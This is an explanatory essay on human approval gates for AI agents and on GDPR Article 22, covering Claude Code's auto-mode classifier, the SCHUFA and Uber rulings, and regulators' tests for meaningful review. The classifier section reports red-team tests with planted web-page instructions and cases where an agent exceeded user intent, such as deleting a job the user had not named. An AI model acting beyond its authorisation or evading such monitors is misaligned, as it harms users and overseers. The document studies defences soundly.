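The scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

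This is good evidence that checking partway through can save time when an agent makes frequent mistakes. But six of the seven trials contained an error, and the simulated agent got each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time. With a more reliable agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks. The experiment also compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show whether the schedule works better than requiring confirmation for the riskiest actions.

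The model accounts only for lost time, and in the experiment the AI agent could always redo a wrong step. By contrast, a letting agent can't reverse a rejection once the applicant has signed for another flat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions also account for money and risk, and require checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the AI agent is.

### How Claude Code's approval classifier works

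When there are more prompts than people can read, a company can use an approval classifier, which is software that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person or decides which calls to send to one. Anthropic's version for Claude Code is called auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

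In auto mode, the user's permission rules still apply first. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any program to run, because those rules would keep the most dangerous commands from ever reaching the classifier.

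The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

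The check has two stages. In the first, the model, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the call, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletion, disabling logs, running untrusted code and changing shared systems.

The classifier also has to check whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that call, because the user hadn't named that job and it might have belonged to somebody else.

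Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination without proper authority. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

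Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

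### Can a classifier replace the user?

Wang and colleagues argue that a system can't decide on its own which actions need confirmation, because intent has to come from the user. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would and wouldn't accept, so a model that checks actions against the request uses an incomplete standard.

They also object that an attacker who can mislead the agent's language model may be able to mislead the guard's as well. They report that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 used "intent anchoring", in which software treats the user's request as a fixed reference and checks each action against it.

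That evidence has dated quickly, because auto mode now does something very similar by default. Anthropic also has a partial answer on security, because the classifier never reads the web pages and files in which attackers hide instructions. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. In a separate pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to expose failures, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

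The argument about intent has stronger support, since the mistaken findings of consent are the kind of error that Wang and colleagues predict. Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Still, a user who knows what they want may not compare it with the command on the screen. Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people mostly don't, and in its own experiment the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Wang and colleagues give reasons why the user's catch rate in the decision rule could be high, while Anthropic presents evidence that it is often low.

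In practice the two positions are fairly close. Wang and colleagues accept that models can filter out clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, and they favour approval that adapts to risk. They cite RTBAS, a research system that prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For a programmer's routine commands, a classifier that hands difficult sessions back to a person seems a reasonable replacement for prompts that nobody reads.

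The letting company's rejections differ because both sides are arguing about what the user wants. If an employee tells the agent to reject everyone who earns less than three times the rent, a classifier that checks for authorisation can reasonably let each email through. That check doesn't cover whether the agent misread a payslip or whether the applicant has savings. As with an approved plan, nobody has considered the individual applicant, so the company may have turned a gated action into a solely automated decision.

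## Which decisions Article 22 of the GDPR covers

The letting company's rejection may fall under Article 22 if nobody considers the applicant individually. The article applies only if there is a decision, software alone produced it, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 requires all three conditions. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the company whose credit scores it concerned.

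### What the words mean

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, relying on recital 71. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide courts but don't bind anyone. Under recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application or online recruitment without human intervention. So a decision needn't be a letter. An agent that moves an application into a folder nobody opens has in effect rejected it. Article 22's wording also includes favourable decisions, since an agent that picks a tenant and issues a lease produces legal effects.

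Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, health or reliability, from their personal data. A simple example is comparing a rental applicant's income with the rent. Profiling alone isn't enough for Article 22 to apply. For example, the article doesn't cover a shop that sorts its customers by likely income if this has no significant consequences for any of them.

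The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes decisions in which a person really takes part. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), by a trade journalist, quotes the 2017 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, which required meaningful involvement, "not a token review".

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. Article 22 sets no minimum size for such effects. "Similarly significantly affects" is vaguer and covers decisions that don't change a person's legal position but matter about as much. Recital 71 lists the refusal of a loan as an example, even though applicants usually have no right to one. The regulation doesn't mention tenants, but refusing someone a flat is very similar and would be hard to treat as less significant.

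The largest recent case concerns drivers' work accounts. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority investigated Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022 and fined the company in August 2026. In its notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, cites Article 22 and the duty to tell people how a company uses their data.

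Uber said it would appeal, so the fine isn't final. The authority objected to suspensions as well as permanent closures. A driver who is suspended for two weeks loses income for that time, which an engineer might overlook by treating a suspension as low-risk because the company can lift it.

### Sorting an agent's actions

The table applies these tests to five things an agent might do without anyone considering the case.

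| Action | Decision about a person? | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a tenant | Yes | Very probably, because the applicant loses a chance of a home |
| Refusing a refund | Yes | Depends on the sum and on what the customer is owed |
| Closing an account | Yes | Usually, because it ends a contract or cuts off income or a service |
| Rescheduling a meeting | Sometimes | Rarely |
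| Deleting the user's own file at their request | No | No |

Refund decisions are the hardest to classify. Refusing €3,000 for a cancelled holiday may be significant, but refusing €12 for a late parcel hardly is. If consumer law entitles the customer to the money, one can argue that even a small refusal has a legal effect, though a wrongful refusal leaves the entitlement intact and the customer can still sue. The wording of Article 22 doesn't resolve this. A cautious company would assume that Article 22 covers a refusal whenever the customer may be legally owed the money, and would let the agent decide on goodwill payments.

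A tool's name is a poor guide to whether Article 22 covers a call to it. Moving a team meeting affects nobody much, but the same calendar function could move a job interview to a day when the candidate has said they can't come. A user who tells an agent to delete an old draft isn't the subject of any decision, though the deletion may deserve a confirmation gate because it's irreversible. But if the file is somebody's application for housing benefit, and the application lapses without it, the deletion may be a decision about that person. A developer who wants to flag Article 22 cases therefore has to check a call's arguments and its consequences.

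The GDPR doesn't apply when an individual processes data in a purely personal or household activity. If someone's agent turns down a friend's dinner invitation, for example, the friend can't invoke Article 22. The exemption doesn't cover professional or commercial activity, so a private landlord who uses an agent to choose a paying tenant would struggle to rely on it. Under recital 18, companies that provide the means for personal or household processing also remain subject to the regulation.

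### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to these decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this works like a right to object, which would let a company automate the decisions until somebody complains, or is a prohibition, which would require the company to qualify for an exception first.

Suppose the letting company's AI agent rejects 300 people in a month and six of them object. The company has six cases to deal with if Article 22 is a right to object, but it needs a legal ground for all 300 rejections if Article 22 is a prohibition.

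The word "right" favours the first reading, as does the article's place in the chapter on data subjects' rights, straight after the right to object. But the rule began as a ban. Rijo traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right.

The exceptions are a better argument for a prohibition. One of them is explicit consent, which a company wouldn't need if it could go ahead whenever the person didn't object. A practical argument is that a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision and so has no reason to object. The data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines. The CJEU settled the question for the current text in SCHUFA, holding that the article lays down "a prohibition in principle"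 that applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score that estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

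OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court was worried about a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know that logic. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

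On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The judges considered the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Scoring was plainly profiling, so they accepted that it was based solely on automated processing. They also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. They concluded that the score significantly affected the applicant, even though a different company sent the refusal.

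The judges also saw a risk that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. A scoring company could describe its work as mere preparation and so avoid having to qualify for an exception, provide the safeguards or explain the logic of its scoring. They concluded that automatically producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. A company that produces such scores therefore needs to qualify for one of the article's exceptions.

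It was unclear whether SCHUFA had a legal basis for producing its scores. The Wiesbaden court considered a German statute, but seriously doubted that it provided one, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The reasoning about "solely" is thin, because the judges concluded that the condition was met from the fact that scoring is profiling, without examining what bank employees did with the scores. That makes the ruling stricter than it may look, since a person's involvement at the bank doesn't stop the score from being a decision if the bank relies on it strongly enough. But the judges gave no threshold for "strongly". They had a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so a lender that treats the score as one factor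 among several could get a different answer.

### Agents that use scores and agents that produce them

The letting company's agent fetches a credit score before it drafts a rejection. If its instructions are to reject everyone below a fixed cutoff, the score determines the outcome for those applicants, so under SCHUFA the credit agency makes a decision when it produces the score. The letting company makes another when its agent sends the rejection, so neither company can avoid Article 22 by attributing the decision to the other. The CJEU didn't have to rule on the lender's refusal in that case, but it allowed for the possibility that such a refusal also falls under Article 22.

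If the agent also weighs savings, rental history and guarantors, and a third of applicants with low scores still get a flat, the credit agency has a much better case that Article 22 does not cover its score, because the score no longer determines who gets a flat. The letting company's rejections are still solely automated if no person takes part, however many factors the agent considers.

An agent can also produce a score. For example, a software firm's agent might rate rental applicants from 0 to 100, and the firm might sell the ratings to landlords. If the landlords nearly always reject applicants with low ratings, the firm is in SCHUFA's position, even if a landlord's employee signs every rejection. This assumes that the firm is a controller in its own right. If it only follows a landlord's instructions, the landlord is responsible for both the rating and the rejection.

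It's less clear how far the ruling applies when everything happens inside one company, as when the letting company's agent drafts a rejection and an employee approves it. The argument about circumvention depended on there being three parties, because one company held the explanation and another issued the refusal. A single controller does both, so that gap doesn't arise. The natural approach is to treat the rejection as the decision and ask whether the employee's part in it was meaningful. An applicant's lawyer could still argue that a recommendation employees almost always follow is already the decision.

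The confirmation rate wouldn't settle that argument. If the agent recommends 250 rejections in a month and the employee confirms 248, the pattern resembles what the Wiesbaden court found at the banks. But a careful employee would also rarely disagree with an accurate agent.

Rankings can hide a decision more completely. Suppose the agent ranks 400 applicants and shows the employee the top 20. Even if the employee reads those 20 files carefully, nobody has considered the other 380 people. The ranking was probably the whole decision for them, and a confirmation gate on the final letter comes too late.

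### The three exceptions

The exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent lift only the prohibition in Article 22. The CJEU stressed that the processing must still comply with the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy, and have one of the legal grounds required for any use of personal data.

The contract exception covers decisions necessary for entering into a contract with the person or carrying one out. It's hard to settle what counts as "necessary". At ten minutes per file, the letting company's employees could read 400 applications a month in about 67 hours. That's expensive but clearly possible, so on a strict reading automation is convenient but not necessary. A bank that offers small loans within seconds, day and night, has a stronger case because it can't offer that product if a person has to read each application. A strict reader would reply that the bank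 chose to design the product that way.

A law of the EU or a member state can also authorise automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion, which recital 71 mentions. The law must protect the people affected. According to the CJEU, it must, among other things, require sound statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data, security, and measures against discrimination, and let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result. A member state can't use such a law to decide in advance whether a company's interests outweigh the individual's.

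Explicit consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a company may not be able to obtain it just by adding a box to the application form. An applicant who will be dropped unless they tick the box has little choice. The company could offer a manual assessment on equal terms to anyone who declines, but it would then need employees who can assess applications, which removes part of the reason for automating. Under recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern a child.

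The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, data about health or sex life, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even if a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract, it may be based on such data only with explicit consent to their use, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

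An agent can easily breach this limit because it reads whole documents. A German payslip may show church tax, which reveals religion, and a letter about benefits may mention a disability. The letting company wants only the income figure, but the language model receives the whole page, and it's difficult to prove afterwards that a detail didn't influence the result. Extracting the income with separate software and passing only that number to the agent is more reliable than telling the model to ignore the rest.

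### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement of when such a decision is allowed, keeping the same three grounds. It would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

For the letting company, the change to the contract exception matters more. Its employees' ability to read the files in 67 hours would no longer count against it. A reasonable argument for the change is that a human could in principle take almost any decision about a contract, so a very strict test would leave the exception covering almost nothing. But the change would also make it easier to drop the human check before a decision, and people would then depend more on reviews afterwards, which they have to request.

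AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also treats the proposal as weakening a key GDPR safeguard. The complaint about making automation easier is fair, but the loss of a general ban is partly a change in wording, since companies would still need one of the three grounds. The United Kingdom has gone further, as its law has generally permitted significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data, Rijo explains.

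Business groups have mostly defended the package as a whole. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it in *Digital omnibus* (2026) as a necessary first step, but complained that it was still largely an administrative clean-up. When the Council began removing the GDPR changes, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

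The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package. White reports that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition also matters for automated decisions, because Article 22 protects people only where the GDPR applies, which is only to personal data.

The Council's early drafts moved sharply away from the Commission's plans. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described one compromise as removing all substance from the proposal. The Council's presidency withdrew a later draft in June 2026 because too few governments supported it, according to *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the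 member states' ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October, then adopted a 179-page negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October.

White's summary of the mandate covers the definition of personal data, pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with substitutes), sensitive data and AI training, but does not mention Article 22. That omission and the deletion EDRi noticed in the first draft make it likely that the Council still doesn't want the Commission's change, though a news summary is weak evidence of a legal text's exact wording. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted in June that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals (a law's explanatory passages) and EDPB guidance. A new recital could influence how courts read Article 22 even if the article stayed the same.

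The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package in *Ranking*. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against the Council's mandate and that Parliament should reach its position in February 2027, when negotiations on a final text could start.

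Regulators are meanwhile preparing to enforce the current Article 22. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools, as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Employers whose agents screen candidates can therefore expect questions about who makes the decisions, probably before any amendment takes effect.

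## When a human confirmation counts as meaningful involvement

At the letting company, an employee clicks "approve" before each rejection email goes out. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if that employee really decides whether to reject the applicant. The company then doesn't have to rely on one of the three exceptions or offer the applicant the later human review that Article 22 guarantees. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to use accurate data.

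Clicking to confirm a decision without considering it does not take the decision outside Article 22, because the software has still determined the outcome. Otherwise, any company could avoid Article 22 by adding a confirmation button.

A company with a token gate may still lawfully send the rejection if one of the Article 22 exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards. But a company that relied on the gate to stay outside Article 22 has probably not checked whether an exception applies or set up the safeguards, so every rejection it sends may be unlawful.

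### The regulators' test

The usual test comes from WP251, the guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes the central passage, under which a controller can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They should also consider all the relevant data.

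Under the guidelines, a decision isn't solely automated if, for example, a program recommends an outcome and a person takes other factors into account before deciding. It still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Controllers should also use their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they process, to record how far a person is involved and at what stage.

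According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 likewise requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Suppose the letting company wants tenants to earn three times the rent, and an applicant for a €900 flat earns €2,400. An employee who only confirms that €2,400 is less than €2,700 is repeating the software's calculation. To consider other factors, the employee could also ask whether the applicant has savings or a guarantor, which the calculation left out.

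The AEPD divides the test into five aspects: authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Authority means the reviewer's job allows them to change the outcome. The AEPD's counterexample is a prison officer who handles an inmate's parole request. The file includes a computer's prediction of whether the inmate will reoffend, but the officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision. Competence means being able to assess both the case and the system's limits. For example, only a health professional in the right specialty can make an informed challenge to an automated diagnosis.

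To have capacity, a reviewer needs a chance to step in before the decision takes effect, the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time. Some decisions, such as whether to let someone board a flight or enter a gym, take effect too quickly for anyone to review them. In other cases the workload makes review impossible. The AEPD imagines a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. Over eight hours, that is about 21 pages a minute.

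Diligence and independence concern how the reviewer uses these powers. A reviewer may defer to the machine out of habit. An employer may also limit how many decisions its staff can dispute, penalise them for disagreeing, or discourage questions because it has spent heavily on the system. The AEPD recommends continuous checks on the process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

The AEPD doesn't say how much weight each aspect carries, but it's hard to see how strength in one could make up for a complete failure in another. For example, a well-trained employee with full authority can't consider a file they have no time to open.

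### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings on drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The law firm BDK Advokati describes the procedure in *Uber judgment*. Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

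This review looks solid on paper, and the lower court had accepted it. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of that earlier ruling, reports that the judge saw human intervention in the decision because both employees had to agree.

The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 page on the appeal, the team worked in Kraków, and Uber had failed to show that its manual investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. It concluded that the three decisions were solely automated and that Uber had infringed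 Article 22.

The court reached a different conclusion about the remaining driver, because Uber had held a personal interview with them before the deactivation. In BDK Advokati's paraphrase, this made real human involvement "sufficiently plausible". Uber relied on the same procedure in all four cases, so the interview seems to have made the difference.

The guidelines don't require every reviewer to interview the person concerned. An interview is good evidence because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacked, and the company can prove that it took place. The ruling is largely about proof. Uber's employees may have examined the other three cases carefully, but Uber couldn't show it. A company that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it for the particular person who complains.

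In the other two rulings, the court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* page on the Ola case, the court held that Ola had wrongly refused its drivers' requests for information, and that drivers needed enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, explains that the court also limited drivers' right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. A company that proves real human involvement may therefore avoid explaining an algorithm that played a crucial part in the outcome. Metikoš prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020.

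The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for a more basic failing. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's notice on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the appeal reaches this dispute, Uber may again have to show what its reviewers did.

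### What regulators say about relying on a supervisor

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on AI agents applies the same five aspects to people who supervise agents. The AEPD explains that using an agent may automate part of a process but doesn't always involve automated decisions under Article 22. That depends on how the controller designs the process, including the human part, and on how it works in practice. If the agent does make such decisions, the controller has to check the exceptions and safeguards and give people meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences.

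The guidance recommends human approval before sensitive actions, such as final decisions in high-risk areas, permanent deletions, payments and outgoing communications. It also suggests that a person who signs a decision about someone else could receive partly anonymised information, to reduce bias. The letting company, for example, might hide the applicant's name and show the payslips.

The AEPD also warns controllers against shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor. An organisation may be tempted to blame the person who approved an action for a failure caused by the system's design. A supervisor should have clearly assigned but limited responsibilities, and their presence doesn't relieve the controller of its duty to choose the agent carefully and design the process well. So if the letting company gives its employee a prompt with nothing to review, it can't answer a rejected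 applicant by saying that the employee clicked "approve".

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) examines the belief that a human check makes a system safe. It lists common but false assumptions, including that no automated decision-making takes place if a human supervises the system. The EDPS objects that a recommendation already reflects many automated steps, such as selecting data and drawing inferences from them. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. This tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking is called automation bias.

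One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS recommends "a presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on recommendations. An organisation should then treat the system as if it were acting alone and design the oversight accordingly.

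This is design advice and doesn't change the law. The EDPS states that it offers no legal interpretation, and it doesn't claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. But the presumption is a sensible basis for planning a confirmation gate, because a company that assumes its reviewers will agree with the agent has a reason to check whether the agent is good enough without them.

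Another assumption on the list is that reviewers can use their formal authority. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In the AEPD's terms, the advisers had authority but lacked capacity and independence.

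Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let the reviewer override it, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the freedom to disagree, and "fitting intentions". The last condition, which goes beyond the wording of the WP251 test, means that the reviewer should be trying to protect the people affected from unfair or harmful decisions. An employee who reads every file but earns a bonus for filling flats quickly might pass the WP251 test but not meet this condition.

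The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into questions for the EU's own institutions, such as whether the task description explicitly allows the reviewer to override the system, whether there is a maximum workload per shift, and whether more than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so ticking every box doesn't prove compliance. It warns that a system that needs frequent human correction isn't ready for use.

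### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets a separate rule on human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

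The people who oversee the system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

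Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

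Apart from that rule, Article 14 concerns what a system enables people to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether someone took part in a particular decision. A recruitment tool with clear explanations and a working override button may satisfy Article 14, but if nobody has read a candidate's file, the employer's rejection of that candidate would still be solely automated. If a recruiter decides carefully, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but Article 14 still applies to the tool because it is a high-risk system.

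The two laws also cover different software. Article 22 can apply to a spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone below a certain income, while Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. The AI Act doesn't list tenant screening by name. An agent that judges whether applicants can afford the rent may fall under the high-risk category for assessing creditworthiness, but it's unclear how far that category extends to letting.

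Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the qualitative side of human oversight. That criticism seems fair. For instance, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether they have resisted it or what minimum share of errors reviewers must catch.

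The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 already applies, so an employer or letting company can't wait until then to decide what its reviewers should do.

### The letting example: approval in four seconds

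Suppose the letting company's prompt shows the applicant's name and the words "Recommendation: reject", and the employee clicks "approve" after four seconds. At that speed, the employee would spend 20 minutes a month approving 300 rejections.

The employee may have some authority, since the prompt also has a button for refusing to send the email. They may also be an experienced letting agent who could assess an application well. But the prompt shows them only a name and a recommendation, so they can't tell a sound rejection from one based on a two-year-old payslip, and they haven't considered the relevant data. Four seconds wouldn't be enough to read the file even if it were on the screen.

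This rejection is almost certainly a solely automated decision. The company needs an exception for it and the other 299, and must give the applicants the safeguards that go with that exception.

The letting company could add a link to the full file and instruct employees to read it, but this would help only if they did. Uber's protocols told its employees to look beyond the software's findings, and the court still wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the decisions. The letting company's log could help the applicant, because a record of an approval after four seconds, with the file unopened, is good evidence that nobody considered the case.

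A second employee who approves the same prompt in another four seconds adds almost nothing. Uber had two reviewers as well.

### The letting example: a review of the file

In the other version, the employee sees the application, payslips, credit report and references, and the agent's reason for recommending rejection. Company policy allows the employee to accept the applicant, reject them or ask for more information. The employee has about ten minutes and writes down the reasons for their decision.

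| Criterion | Name and recommendation, four seconds | Full file, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A button to refuse, but perhaps no guidance on using it | Clear permission to decide otherwise |
| Competence | Of no use without a file | Training in checking documents and in the agent's known errors |
| Relevant data | Not shown | Shown, including the original documents |
| Capacity | No time to consider anything | Enough time for an ordinary application |
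| Diligence | No sign of it | Reasons that refer to this applicant |
| Independence | Unknown | No quota and no penalty for disagreeing |
| Likely result under Article 22 | Solely automated | Not solely automated |

The employee reviewing the applicant who earns €2,400 and wants the €900 flat sees that the payslip is two years old and asks for a recent one. The new payslip shows the same income, and the file contains no evidence of savings or a guarantor, so the employee rejects the application and records these facts. This is the result the agent recommended, but the decision is probably outside Article 22. A reviewer can have a real influence on an outcome without changing it, provided they could have changed it and seriously considered doing so.

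Neither Article 22 nor the guidelines' passage on human involvement requires the employee to write down reasons. After the Uber ruling, though, written reasons are an obvious way to prove that the review took place. They prove little if the employee pastes "Reviewed and agreed" into 300 files or accepts the agent's draft explanation without reading it.

Real review also takes far more time. At ten minutes each, 300 rejections take 50 hours a month instead of 20 minutes. If a manager then told the employee to clear 100 files a day, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours a day and would soon become a formality again. The company's screen and written policy would still be the same, which is why the AEPD's attention to how a process works in practice is important.

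### Where the law is unsettled

These two versions are easy to classify, but many real gates fall between them. The GDPR doesn't define "solely" or set a minimum review time. The guidelines are influential but don't bind the courts. In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU didn't explain what an employee has to do when a company uses its own software's recommendation.

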